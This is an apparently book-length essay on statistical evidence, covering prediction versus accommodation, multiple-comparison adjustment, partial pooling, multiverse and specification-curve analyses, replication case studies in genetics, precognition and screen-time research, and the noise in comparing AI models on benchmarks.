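Suppose a straight line with two adjustable parameters fits some points with a log probability of −20, and a curve with eight parameters fits them better, at −16. Subtracting one for each parameter gives the line a score of −22 and the curve a score of −24, so the line should predict new points more accurately despite its worse fit.

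Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Annie Accommodator builds her theory from all of it, while Penny Predictor builds hers from one part and correctly predicts the rest. If both theories are available and someone can calculate their scores, it makes no difference that only Penny made predictions. If nobody else knows what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit her data, and Annie has no such evidence. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on which situation is more common in science.

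Their argument relies on two comparisons of likelihood. One published objection is that there is no good reason to accept the second, and that the argument also has an unexpected implication in favour of accommodation. In any case, a successful prediction can reveal a sound method only if an overfitted theory would probably have failed. Predicting only the direction of a difference between two groups is a poor test, since half of all guesses would pass.

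Historians disagree about whether scientists give predictions extra credit. Stephen Brush found that the timing of evidence did not matter in several episodes, including the acceptance of general relativity after astronomers observed starlight bending near the sun. He thought it did matter for Mendeleev's periodic table, which predicted undiscovered elements. Worrall and the historian Eric Scerri dispute even that case. These episodes involve large, striking successes, which are much harder to get by luck than a small difference between two groups.

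### When an unplanned test is the better one

Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, defend unplanned tests. They accept that a result cannot support a hypothesis if it is already part of the argument for that hypothesis. But they think readers can check for this by reading the argument, without knowing when it was written. One result may also suggest a hypothesis that a different result in the same data then tests.

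In Rubin and Donkin's main example, a researcher preregisters a comparison of men's and women's self-esteem on a five-item questionnaire. A routine check shows that the answers to the five items don't agree well enough, apparently because the researcher made a mistake in wording item 4. Without that item, the questionnaire is reliable. The planned test with five items and the unplanned test with four give contradictory results. Rubin and Donkin argue that the unplanned test deserves more weight, because it uses the better measure and because the reason for dropping the item has nothing to do with how men and women scored.

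That seems right as they tell it, but it wouldn't be if the researcher had looked into item 4 only because the planned test failed. Had the test succeeded, the faulty item would have stayed in. The American result on arm strength raises this doubt because it became significant after the researchers dropped two items. A researcher can remove the doubt by finalizing the questionnaire before looking at which participants are men and which are women.

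Unplanned tests can also count against a researcher's own explanation. Rubin and Donkin cite a 2019 study of awe and interest in science. Its preregistered results were consistent with the theory, but exploratory analyses suggested that awe might have its effects simply because it is a pleasant emotion. Such results are less suspect than most unplanned findings because the researcher had little reason to look for them.

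Rubin and Donkin add that preregistration may have biases of its own. Researchers may cling to a plan because they have published it, and readers may credit a theory with a prediction that was only the researcher's lucky guess. But the evidence for the first bias comes from research on people in general rather than on scientists, and Rubin and Donkin admit that they cannot estimate how large either bias is. They claim that an exploratory test can be more convincing than a planned one, not that it usually is.

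Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation, or fitting a hypothesis to existing data, has a different advantage. A scientist who has already announced a hypothesis has a motive to invent or distort data that confirm it. In the early 1900s, for instance, more than 40 French scientists reported seeing the effects of N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that the physicist René Blondlot claimed to have discovered. A scientist who is fitting a hypothesis to data can change the hypothesis instead of the data. Dellsén therefore argues that, other things being equal, accommodated data are more likely to be accurate, which makes the hypothesis they support more likely to be correct.

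The size of this advantage depends on how common fraud and self-deception are. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they aren't. If predicted data are accurate 95 percent of the time and accommodated data 99 percent, its probability is 0.775 after a prediction and 0.795 after an accommodation. Dellsén doesn't claim that accommodation is better overall, and regards his argument as compatible with weak predictivism. The argument assumes that a scientist without a favourite hypothesis has no reason to tamper with the data. But someone who needs any significant result does have a reason, and Dellsén's definition of manipulation includes leaving out measurements that don't fit.

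### What readers lose when the search is hidden

Bayesians need to know how probable the data were if the hypothesis is false. Someone who has only the published report needs to know how probable such a report was, which depends on how the researcher searched. If a study has 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-positive rate, a significant result is 16 times as probable when the effect exists as when it doesn't. In a simulation by Simmons and his co-authors, a researcher who could choose among all the analyses had a 61 percent chance of a false positive. A significant result then multiplies the odds that the effect exists by only 1.6, even if the researcher was certain to find any real effect.

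Checking whether a result appears in the argument for its own hypothesis, as Rubin and Donkin recommend, is therefore not enough. An article can pass that check and still leave out twenty analyses that didn't work. Akaike's score has the same weakness, because it counts the adjustable parameters in the published model but not the other models the researcher tried and abandoned.

Someone who gives prediction no special credit can still value a dated research plan as evidence of what the researcher did. Bayesians and defenders of strict procedure should reach much the same verdict on a small effect when researchers hide how they searched for it. If researchers disclose everything, a Bayesian can weigh an unplanned result directly, while a strict proceduralist may still want it repeated on new data.

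Researchers can search for effects by trying many analyses of one outcome or by testing many separate outcomes. Trying many analyses makes a favourable report likely even if there is no effect. Testing many outcomes need not change the evidence about any one of them, provided the reader knows how plausible that effect was before the test. Some statisticians conclude that researchers shouldn't adjust their results for the number of comparisons at all.

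### The case against adjusting for multiple comparisons

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made this case in 1990 in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*. Adjustment treats chance as the default explanation for a whole set of associations, and he thought this contradicted science's basic assumption that nature follows regular laws. Adjustment also reduces false alarms only by making researchers miss more real associations. Rothman thought scientists should risk following some wrong leads rather than miss real ones.

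Adjusting for the number of tests can seem arbitrary. Suppose one team tests a single industrial solvent for a link with a disease and gets a p-value of 0.01. Another team gets identical figures for that solvent but also tests nine others. With a Bonferroni correction, the second team needs a p-value of 0.005 or less, so it must dismiss the association the first team reports. Yet workers exposed to the solvent face the same risk whichever team studied them. It is also unclear which tests to count together, since the second team could have published ten separate articles.

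Rothman's argument works best if the team reports all ten solvents and treats a significant association as a lead to follow up. It does not protect a reader who sees only the most striking result. It also does not correct the size of that result, although the largest of ten noisy estimates is usually too large.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, try to correct the size of estimated effects. They reject the usual adjustments, arguing that effects in social science are almost never exactly zero, so protecting the null hypothesis guards against the wrong error. They worry instead about getting an effect's direction wrong or its size badly wrong. The Bonferroni correction widens the margin of error but doesn't change the estimate.

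Their example is an American programme that provided home visits and child care for premature and low-birthweight babies at eight sites. When each site was tested separately, the programme had a significant effect on children's test scores at seven. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to five, and controlling the false discovery rate left six. None of these methods uses the fact that the results at any seven sites suggest roughly what to expect at the eighth.

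### Estimating all the comparisons together

Gelman and his co-authors recommend partial pooling, which means estimating all the effects in one model that pulls noisy estimates towards their common mean. The model treats the true effects as spread around that mean, and uses the data to estimate both the mean and the spread. In the simplest case, the estimate for one effect is

pooled estimate = (m/t² + d/s²) / (1/t² + 1/s²)

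where d is the raw difference, s is its standard error, m is the mean of the true effects and t is their standard deviation. The remaining uncertainty, called the posterior standard deviation, is 1/√(1/t² + 1/s²).

Suppose a researcher compares two groups on 20 outcomes. Each difference has a standard error of 3, and the true differences are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The largest raw difference is 6.

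1. Taken alone, the difference is two standard errors from zero, so it is significant with a p-value of about 0.046.
2. The formula gives the raw difference a weight of 1/9 and the common mean of zero a weight of 1.
3. The pooled estimate is (6/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 0.6.
4. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√(1 + 1/9), or about 0.95.
5. The probability that the true difference is positive is about 74 percent, compared with nearly 98 percent for someone who took the 6 at face value.

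The pooled estimate is right on average even though the researcher picked out the largest difference. With these figures, the raw differences have a standard deviation of √(9 + 1), or about 3.2, and the largest of 20 will average about 5.9, nine tenths of which is noise. Noticing the difference after the fact doesn't make the estimate any worse, because the model already includes the 19 smaller differences.

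Gelman and colleagues tested the method on simulated data modelled on a study of coaching for the SAT, a college admission test, in eight American schools. They compared the effect of coaching between all 28 pairs of schools and repeated this 1,000 times. The standard errors ranged from 9 to 18 points.

| | Separate estimates | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| True effects with a standard deviation of 5 points | | |
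| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant comparisons with the right sign | 63% | 89% |
| Simulations with at least one significant comparison | 47% | 5% |
| True effects with a standard deviation of 10 points | | |
| Comparisons that were significant | 12% | 3% |
| Significant comparisons with the right sign | 86% | 96% |

With small effects, separate estimates were not much better than chance at showing which of two schools had benefited more, even when the difference was significant. Pooling prevented most of these mistakes, but it clearly reduced power compared with making no correction. With the larger effects, separate estimates gave about ten correct and significant comparisons in every hundred, and pooling gave about three. Gelman and his co-authors nonetheless say in their introduction that pooling doesn't reduce power as many traditional corrections do.

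Unlike a Bonferroni correction, pooling adapts to the data. When Gelman and his co-authors compared average mathematics scores across American states, where the real differences are large compared with the noise, pooling made little difference. It also allowed more confident comparisons than the official correction for the false discovery rate.

Pooling depends on the assumed spread of the effects, and 20 comparisons don't measure that spread precisely. In the example with a raw difference of 6, the data would also be compatible with a spread of 3, which would make the pooled estimate 3 instead of 0.6. A full Bayesian analysis averages over the possible spreads, so its estimate falls between the extremes and is more uncertain.

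The model also assumes that nobody has reason to expect one effect to be larger than another. That was plausible for eight sites running the same programme. Gelman and his co-authors don't recommend the model for a study with five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups, where it would treat 120 quite different effects as interchangeable. If one effect really is large and the rest are close to zero, simple pooling will shrink the estimate of the large effect as well as the noise in the others.

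A theory can help here by giving researchers a reason to expect a particular effect. Suppose a well-supported theory had implied a difference of about 4 on the outcome where the researcher found 6, with the same spread of 1 around that figure. The pooled estimate would be 4.2 instead of 0.6. This estimate depends more on the theory than on the data, so choosing the 4 after seeing the 6 would be a serious mistake. The formula would still give 4.2, but readers would have good reason not to accept it.

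### Why pooling fails when only one comparison is reported

Someone who sees only the largest of the 20 differences cannot do this calculation, because they cannot tell from a single estimate of 6 with a standard error of 3 how widely the other effects are spread. Without that information, the natural estimate is 6, ten times the pooled one. A reader who knew from earlier research that such effects have a standard deviation of about 1 could still shrink the estimate to 0.6, but for many newly noticed effects there is no such research.

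The paper's argument depended on partial pooling from the beginning. On the blog page where Gelman (2008) announced it, someone who appears to be one of its authors replied that people who don't use partial pooling do have to worry about multiple comparisons. The "usually" in the paper's title is easy to misread, since researchers usually don't pool their estimates.

*In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, which Gelman wrote six years later, discusses the article alongside his work with Loken on forking paths and mentions that he was by then spending lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons. The two papers are compatible. The article describes what researchers can do with a full set of comparisons. In the studies that the forking-paths paper describes, the researcher chose one analysis after looking at the data, so most of the other estimates were never calculated and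 a model cannot pool them.

Kanazawa's study of attractive parents shows both problems. Gelman and his co-authors count 20 comparisons that he could reasonably have made, given five ways of grouping the attractiveness ratings and four ways of using the survey's three waves. They concede that a Bonferroni correction might be reasonable here, because real differences in the sex ratio are close to zero. It would lower the significance threshold to 0.0025, well below his p-value of 0.015. A Bayesian analysis that allowed for the usual size of such differences gave only a 58 percent probability that attractive parents have more daughters, and estimated the difference at well under 1 percentage point.

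Even a full model doesn't guarantee a low rate of false findings. *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (*Methods in Ecology and Evolution*, 2019) concludes that models with partial pooling can still have a multiple comparisons problem. It proposes an index for judging whether an analysis is likely to keep the chance of at least one false finding below the chosen limit.

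### Reporting every defensible analysis

Partial pooling deals with many different effects. When researchers are unsure how to analyse a single effect, they can run every defensible analysis and report all the results. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel called this a multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They applied it to research by Durante's team on fertility, religiosity and political attitudes, and showed that relying on a single version of the processed data can mislead.

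The number of analyses grows quickly. Three rules for excluding participants, two ways of scoring the outcome and four sets of control variables give 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 analyses. If the effect is significant in 22 of them, the researcher's choices hardly matter. If it is significant in only three, all of which use the same exclusion rule, readers know to question that rule. The study of the Beatles song would have looked fragile at once, since its result depended on the adjustment for father's age.

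Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who ran the Beatles study, developed a related method in *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020). They graph the estimates from smallest to largest, mark which choices produced each one, and then test the whole set together. In an experiment, for example, they can randomly shuffle the labels that show who received the treatment, run all 24 analyses on the shuffled data and record the median estimate. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the median tends to be when the treatment has no effect. If the real median is larger than all but ten of the shuffled ones, the set as a whole has a one-sided p-value of about 0.01.

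The joint test is necessary because the analyses use mostly the same data. If a sample contains a difference by chance, most of the 24 analyses will show it, so their agreement does not amount to 24 separate confirmations. The test accounts for this overlap within a single hypothesis, but it doesn't correct for testing many hypotheses. A researcher who applied it to 20 false hypotheses at the 5 percent level would expect one to pass. It also doesn't remove a bias that all the analyses share, such as an unmeasured background cause, so a correlation due to the crud factor can pass easily.

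Someone also has to decide which analyses are defensible, often after seeing the data. A researcher can make a result look robust by including many trivial variations on an analysis that works, and a critic can add poor analyses until the effect seems to vanish. The share of significant results therefore means little unless readers accept the choice of analyses. The AI agents that measured stock trading in dollars got the opposite result from those that counted shares. Both analyses were defensible, but the average of their results doesn't describe anything. Researchers need at least a clear idea of what they are trying to measure before they can say which analyses belong together.

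## What the record of small effects shows

Researchers have retested several well-known small effects on samples far larger than the originals. The results show how well a theory, a strict procedure or the evidence itself would have protected readers from being misled by the first reports. A retest could show that an effect was absent, much smaller than reported, or real but wrongly explained.

### Genes chosen for a biological reason

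Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37 percent of the variation in people's risk of depression. Researchers who first looked for the genes responsible could test only a few, so they picked "candidate genes" that seemed likely to matter given what they knew of the illness. The most popular candidate carries the instructions for the serotonin transporter, the protein that the most common antidepressants block. Part of this gene comes in a short and a long version. Early studies disagreed about whether the version a person carried was linked to depression. Avshalom Caspi and colleagues had suggested that such conflicts might arise because a gene matters only in certain environments. In 2003 they reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version. By mid-2018 other researchers had cited their article more than 8,000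 times.

The 2022 review *Major Depressive Disorder* counts more than 1,500 studies of over 200 candidate genes, with conflicting results. In 2011 Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed 103 psychiatric studies from the previous decade that tested for interactions between a candidate gene and the environment. The median sample was 345 people. Of the first reports of an interaction, 96 percent were significant, compared with 27 percent of replication attempts. The failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones.

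In 2019 a group of geneticists preregistered a test of the approach for depression. They found 18 genes that at least ten articles had studied, and for 16 of these they could identify one variant that most of the articles focused on. They examined these variants in samples of 62,000 to 443,000 people, using eight measures of depression and five of hardship, such as childhood trauma. For each variant, they ran eight tests of a direct effect and 32 of an interaction. They corrected only for the number of variants, which gave a lenient threshold of 0.05 / 16, or about 0.003. Chance alone should have produced about two significant results among the 640 tests. They found one, a direct effect so small that detecting it reliably would take over 100,000 people. None of the interactions was significant, including the one Caspi had reported.

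Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely, so the geneticists simulated very poor measurement. Even if a coin toss had decided half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma, they would almost certainly have found an effect that a study of 1,000 people would have a 50 percent chance of detecting. Their data also showed clearly that childhood trauma raises the odds of depression, by about 66 percent. The 18 genes as a set were no more closely related to depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, was associated with depression in one dataset but not in the other.

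Researchers had a theory for choosing each of these genes, but in Oberauer and Lewandowsky's terms, it was the kind that only suggests where to look. The idea that serotonin affects mood does not imply that this variant must change the risk of depression, let alone by how much. When the direct effects proved hard to replicate, researchers could keep the idea and test interactions or other variants in the same gene. Someone who asked only whether a finding had a theory behind it would have accepted most of this literature.

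### Searching the genome without a theory

In a genome-wide association study, researchers test millions of common variants without favouring any gene, and accept only associations with p-values below 5 × 10⁻⁸. One such study of depression compared 135,458 patients with 344,901 other people. Its strongest variant changed the odds of depression by only 4.4 percent.

A study would need about 34,000 people to detect that variant with 80 percent power at the ordinary threshold of 0.05. With 345 people, power would be about 6 percent, and roughly one significant result in five would have the wrong sign. If most variants have effects no larger than this, the candidate-gene researchers had little chance of confirming a true association even if they had guessed the right gene.

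In 2017, Cameron Palmer and Itsik Pe'er examined how often genome-wide associations replicate for traits that vary by degree. They found 39 studies that had reported their sample sizes accurately and had retested 707 associations in people of similar ancestry. After correcting the original estimates for the exaggeration caused by selecting significant results, they predicted that 458 associations would replicate, and 457 did. About a third failed to replicate, as expected given the limited power of the new samples. However, most papers gave too little information to check, and associations replicated less well than expected when the new sample had a different ancestry.

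The geneticists who retested the candidate genes made a similar check for depression. They took the 16 strongest associations from one dataset and looked for them in another, where the median power to detect them was only 14 percent. They expected two to seven to replicate, and three did.

In 2025 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium published an analysis of 688,808 people with depression and over 4.3 million without it, from 29 countries. It reported 697 associations. Scores that combined many variants explained at most 5.8 percent of the variation in people's liability to depression. The associations turned up more often than expected among genes that antidepressants act on, so the reasoning behind the candidate genes had some merit, but researchers couldn't use it to work out which variants to test.

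These effects have held up, and so have their sizes once researchers allow for selection. But the effects are still mostly unexplained. An association of this kind doesn't show how a variant affects depression, and it doesn't always show which gene the variant acts through.

### A misleading signal in the genetics of height

Large samples and tiny p-values protected geneticists from error much less well when they added up thousands of small effects. Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans. From 2012, several groups reported that variants associated with greater height are also more common in the north, by more than random drift could explain, and concluded that natural selection was responsible. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) lists nine earlier papers that reported strong evidence for selection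 on height, most of them with p-values below 0.00001.

To compare populations, researchers multiply each variant's estimated effect on height by its frequency in a population, then add up the results. Most took these estimates from the GIANT consortium, which had combined 79 studies with 253,288 people in total. Ancestry had slightly distorted the estimates. If northerners are taller partly because of their diet, for instance, any variant more common in the north will seem to add a little height even if it does nothing. Geneticists call this population stratification and adjust for it, but the adjustment works less well in small studies, and some of the 79 were small.

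Such errors can be too small to notice in any one variant and still make up most of the total. Suppose each of 1,700 estimates is biased by a tenth of its standard error, always in the direction that makes northerners look genetically taller. If the variants have equal weight, these biases add up to 170 standard errors. The random errors partly cancel, so they typically add up to only about √1,700, or 41, standard errors. The sum is then about four times as large as random error would normally make it, even without any selection.

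Berg's team, and Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019) in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, repeated the comparison with estimates from UK Biobank, a single large study whose participants mostly have British ancestry. Both teams included researchers who had helped to establish the original finding. The GIANT and UK Biobank estimates agreed closely, with a genetic correlation of 0.94, but led to different conclusions. When Sohail and colleagues included all variants with p-values below 0.01, the probability that drift alone would make European populations differ so much was 10⁻²²⁰ with the GIANT estimates and 5 × 10⁻⁷ with those from UK Biobank. With estimates from comparisons between siblings, who share the same ancestry, the excess difference disappeared. The individual variants that passed GIANT's strict threshold remained credible, and the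 problem came mainly from adding up large numbers of weaker ones.

Earlier researchers knew about this danger and tried to rule it out. One group used about 17,500 pairs of siblings, which should have removed the influence of ancestry, and still found the signal. But Berg and colleagues explain that a computational bug had left that influence in the data, and the signal disappeared when the group released corrected estimates in 2018. Other studies that seemed to confirm the signal took their list of variants from GIANT, so they were not fully independent of it.

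Some selection for height may still have occurred. One earlier claim was that variants linked to height had become more common in Britain over the last 2,000 years. The correlation between a measure of this recent selection and the strength of a variant's link with height was 0.078 with the GIANT estimates and practically zero with the UK Biobank estimates. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.012 from sibling data, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.020. If that result holds, the effect exists but is less than a sixth of the size first reported.

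### Nine experiments on precognition

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in all, that seemed to show that people can sense future events. Eight gave significant results. In the first, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the side at random only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, the students were right 53.1 percent of the time (p = 0.01). With other pictures they did no better than chance.

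The crud factor cannot explain this result, because no background cause connects a guess with a random choice made later. Critics pointed to flexible analysis instead. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and three colleagues noted that the first experiment had used several kinds of picture, any of which might have given a significant result. Gelman and Loken added that a difference between the sexes would also have seemed a natural finding, such as men doing well with erotic pictures and women with romantic ones. Bem denied that he had arrived at his hypothesis by exploring the data.

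Bayesian analysis did not settle the argument. Wagenmakers and his colleagues ran a Bayesian version of ten of Bem's tests and found more than weak evidence for precognition in only one. Bem and two statisticians replied that this analysis assumed unrealistically large effects. When they assumed smaller ones, they found very strong evidence for precognition.

The dispute mattered well beyond parapsychology because Bem had used procedures and statistical tools common in social psychology, according to *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* (2020). In *Failing the Future* (2012), Ritchie, Wiseman and French preregistered three attempts to repeat another of his experiments, in which practising words after a memory test had seemed to improve performance on it. They found no effect among 150 participants (p = 0.83).

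In the Transparent Psi Project, reported in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs et al., 2023), believers and sceptics, including Bem, agreed on a design for repeating the first experiment. Several laboratories ran it, the software sent the data to a public archive as they came in, and outside auditors monitored the work. Roughly 2,100 people made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures, and 49.89 percent of the guesses were correct. The standard error was about 0.26 percentage points, so the study would almost certainly have detected a true rate of 53 percent.

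A later project by Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, followed the same procedures and found an effect that nobody had predicted. In its first study, participants guessed correctly 49.48 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The researchers treated this as a new hypothesis and tested it on another 127,000 guesses. The rate was 49.65 percent (p = 0.013), so an effect noticed after the fact had passed a large confirmatory test. They then collected 217,800 more guesses, and the rate was 50.07 percent. The combined rate for the two later studies was about 49.92 percent, one standard error below chance.

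In Oberauer and Lewandowsky's example, one successful repeat made an effect 94 percent likely to be real. But their calculation started from a prior probability of 6 percent, and an effect that conflicts with known physics should start much lower. The second study's result lay 2.5 standard errors from chance, which makes it at most about 22 times as probable under a real effect as under chance. Someone who had given the effect a probability of 1 in 1,000 should therefore have raised it to about 2 percent at most. Walleczek and colleagues also consider an error of method, such as a false positive, more plausible than a real effect.

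### Screens, potatoes and adolescent well-being

Most of the evidence on whether screen time affects teenagers comes from surveys of teenagers who chose how much time to spend on screens. Researchers had drawn conflicting conclusions from such surveys before 2019, when Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published an analysis of three of them, covering 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. The British survey alone allowed more than 600 million combinations of measures and control variables, so Orben and Przybylski ran about 20,000 of them as part of a specification curve. Adolescents who used more technology reported slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being.

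They then compared this association with others in the same surveys, which gives a rough idea of the background level of correlation. Eating potatoes regularly had nearly as negative an association with well-being as technology use did, wearing glasses had a more negative one, and being bullied had a far more negative one. Few people think potatoes make teenagers unhappy, so an association of this size is weak evidence that screens do. But the comparison doesn't show that screens are harmless, since a real effect can be as small as a spurious one.

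Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the analysis underestimated the harm. They objected that it combined social media with television and other technology, and that some of its control variables might be consequences of heavy use. If social media damages a girl's relationship with her parents, adjusting for that relationship removes part of the effect. Twenge and Haidt later ran their own specification curves with new co-authors, separating social media from other uses and girls from boys. They reported much stronger associations for girls who used social media, up to about −0.2 in standardised terms.

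Percentages of variance can also make an association sound less important than it is. Suppose that 10 percent of adolescents are depressed. An association that explains 0.4 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If we split adolescents into two equal groups, heavier and lighter users, that correlation implies that about 11 percent of the heavier users are depressed and 9 percent of the lighter ones. A correlation of 0.2 would imply about 13 percent and 7 or 8 percent. Comparing only the most extreme users makes the difference look larger. Twenge and Keith Campbell reported that heavy users of digital media were between 48 and 171 percent more likely than light users to be unhappy, to have low well-being or to show risk factors for suicide.

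None of these figures shows what causes what. Unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones, and family troubles may lead to both unhappiness and phone use. Orben, Przybylski and Tobias Dienlin followed more than 12,000 British adolescents over several years and found that changes in a person's social media use were at most weakly related to changes in their life satisfaction. That design rules out stable differences between people as an explanation, but not events that affect social media use and life satisfaction at the same time.

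More participants would make the estimates more precise without solving this problem. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, call the result "precision without validity". They also point out that many teams analyse the same public datasets, and that even if each team corrects for its own comparisons, nobody corrects for the comparisons made across all the teams.

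The association between screen use and well-being would therefore probably appear again in a similar survey. Its size depends on which kind of use and which teenagers researchers examine. They have not proven that screens cause the difference in well-being.

### Whether psychology can build on small effects

Friedrich Götz, Samuel Gosling and Jason Rentfrow think psychologists should learn from the success of genetics. In 2022 they called small effects "the indispensable foundation for a cumulative psychological science". They argued that most behaviour has many causes, so any one cause will usually have a small effect, and that rewarding large effects encourages researchers to exaggerate. They added that small effects can matter when they accumulate over time or across many people.

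True effects in psychology are probably often smaller than the published ones. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* cites a comparison in which the median correlation was 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. The two sets of studies may have examined different questions, but a gap that large would be surprising if published estimates were accurate.

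Primbs and colleagues reject the comparison with genetics. Geneticists can list the genes and measure them quickly and accurately, whereas nobody has a complete list of psychological traits, and many questionnaires are too crude to measure a small effect reliably. Many hypotheses in psychology also require an experiment or concern an interaction, so researchers can't test them all in one enormous dataset. Even with perfect measurement, psychologists would have to distinguish small effects of interest from crud. Primbs and colleagues also argue that journals favour significant effects, not large ones.

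Aspirin is a popular example of a small effect that matters. Götz and his co-authors cite its correlation of 0.03 with the prevention of heart attacks. In the American trial behind this figure, 189 of about 11,000 doctors who took a placebo had a heart attack, compared with 104 of about 11,000 who took aspirin. Aspirin nearly halved the risk, and the correlation is tiny only because few people in either group had a heart attack. Primbs and colleagues borrow a comparison with bulletproof vests, which barely affect the death rate in a population where hardly anyone gets shot. Psychologists rarely study samples in which most people could not benefit, so the tiny correlations they find seldom come from large effects like aspirin's. Researchers on implicit bias have claimed that their small effects accumulate over time, but have not demonstrated this or explained how it would happen.

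A further objection is that typical studies cannot measure small effects well enough to build on. Davis-Stober, Dana and colleagues (2023), in *Better Accuracy for Better Science . . . Through Random Conclusions*, imagine two laboratories that compare a treatment with a control. In the second laboratory, faulty software swaps the two averages half the time, so a coin toss decides which group seems to have done better. The second laboratory's average squared error is larger than the first's by a factor of

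ratio = 1 + nδ²/2

where n is the number of people per group and δ is the true difference in standard deviations. With 45 people per group and a true difference of 0.15, the ratio is only 1.5, and the two laboratories' results look much the same. In most of the fields that Davis-Stober and colleagues considered, the median power to detect a difference of 0.2 was between 11 and 16 percent, which corresponds to ratios of 1.5 to 1.9. They suggest a ratio of at least 3. That requires 100 people per group for a difference of 0.2, and 400 for a difference of 0.1.

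They call the results of such studies indistinguishable from random conclusions, which is too strong if it means that the direction is as likely to be wrong as right. The ratio measures an estimate's total error. At a ratio of 1.5, the first laboratory gets the direction right about 76 percent of the time, and about 96 percent of its significant results have the right sign. Size is a much greater problem, since every significant estimate is at least 2.8 times the true effect.

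Their objection applies only to small effects measured in small studies. The strongest variant in the depression study had a tiny effect, but the estimate was nearly nine standard errors from zero, a ratio of about 80. Götz and his co-authors can therefore cite genetics as proof that a science can build on small effects, but only if psychologists also collect samples that large.

### What separates the successes from the failures

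The reports about candidate genes and precognition failed because researchers had picked favourable results from noisy data. Much larger samples and a fixed analysis were enough to reveal the error. The evidence for natural selection on height failed because of bias, and a larger sample with the same bias would have made it look more convincing. Research on screen use may have a similar problem, but nobody has yet found data that settle the question.

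Having a theory beforehand doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. The candidate-gene findings failed even though they had a biological rationale, and the genome-wide associations that replicated had none. Knowledge of what is plausible was more useful. Physics gave good reason to doubt precognition, even after a preregistered study had seemed to confirm an anomaly. With a rough idea of how large an effect one variant could have, the candidate-gene researchers would have known that a few hundred people were far too few.

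Genetics also has an advantage over most survey research. Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene more or less at random, so few background causes can link a particular variant to a trait. This keeps the crud factor low, and the main remaining risk is a chance result, which a strict threshold guards against. The main exception is ancestry, which affects both the variants people carry and the environments they live in, and which distorted the height scores. Teenagers don't receive their screen time at random, so a strict threshold gives much less protection in that research.

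Repeating a study helped only when the new data didn't share the old errors. The faulty sibling data seemed to confirm selection on height because they contained the same influence of ancestry as the original estimates. The UK Biobank data revealed the problem because the participants were much more alike in ancestry. The comparison also required estimates for non-significant variants, where most of the false signal had built up. GIANT and UK Biobank researchers had made those estimates public, whereas a typical candidate-gene article covered only a few variants that its authors had chosen.

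## How large a gap between two AI models must be to exceed noise

People who compare AI models have an advantage over psychologists and geneticists. They can put exactly the same questions to two models, and they can repeat a question without the model remembering its first answer. This should make noise easy to measure, but few of them measure it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16 percent of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

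### What can change from one score to the next

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. In the simplest case, a model answers each question in text and gets 1 point if its answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Its score is the average number of points per question.

A second version of the benchmark might have questions that are a little easier or harder for a particular model. Even on the same questions, a model's score might change between runs, because a language model picks its words partly at random. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists other sources of variation, including the hardware and the environment in which a model works. If another model marks the answers, its marking varies too.

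Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions once and score close to 80 percent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats such questions as a random sample from an imaginary, unlimited supply of similar ones. The standard error of one score is then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The gap between the two scores contains the errors of both. If those errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 1.8 points and a 95 percent margin of about 3.5 points, so a lead of 3 points would not be significant.

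That calculation applies to models that answered different questions. When both models answer the same 1,000, an unusually hard set lowers both scores but changes the gap much less. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right contribute to the gap, and on most questions both models are right or both are wrong.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and on 100 of them exactly one model is right. If the models were equally good, each would win about half of those 100, as in 100 tosses of a coin. The difference between their wins would have a standard error of √100 = 10 questions, which is 1 point on the benchmark. The gap needed to exceed noise is therefore about 2 points, instead of 3.5 without pairing, so one model has to win by roughly 60 to 40. This is McNemar's test, the simplest example of a paired comparison.

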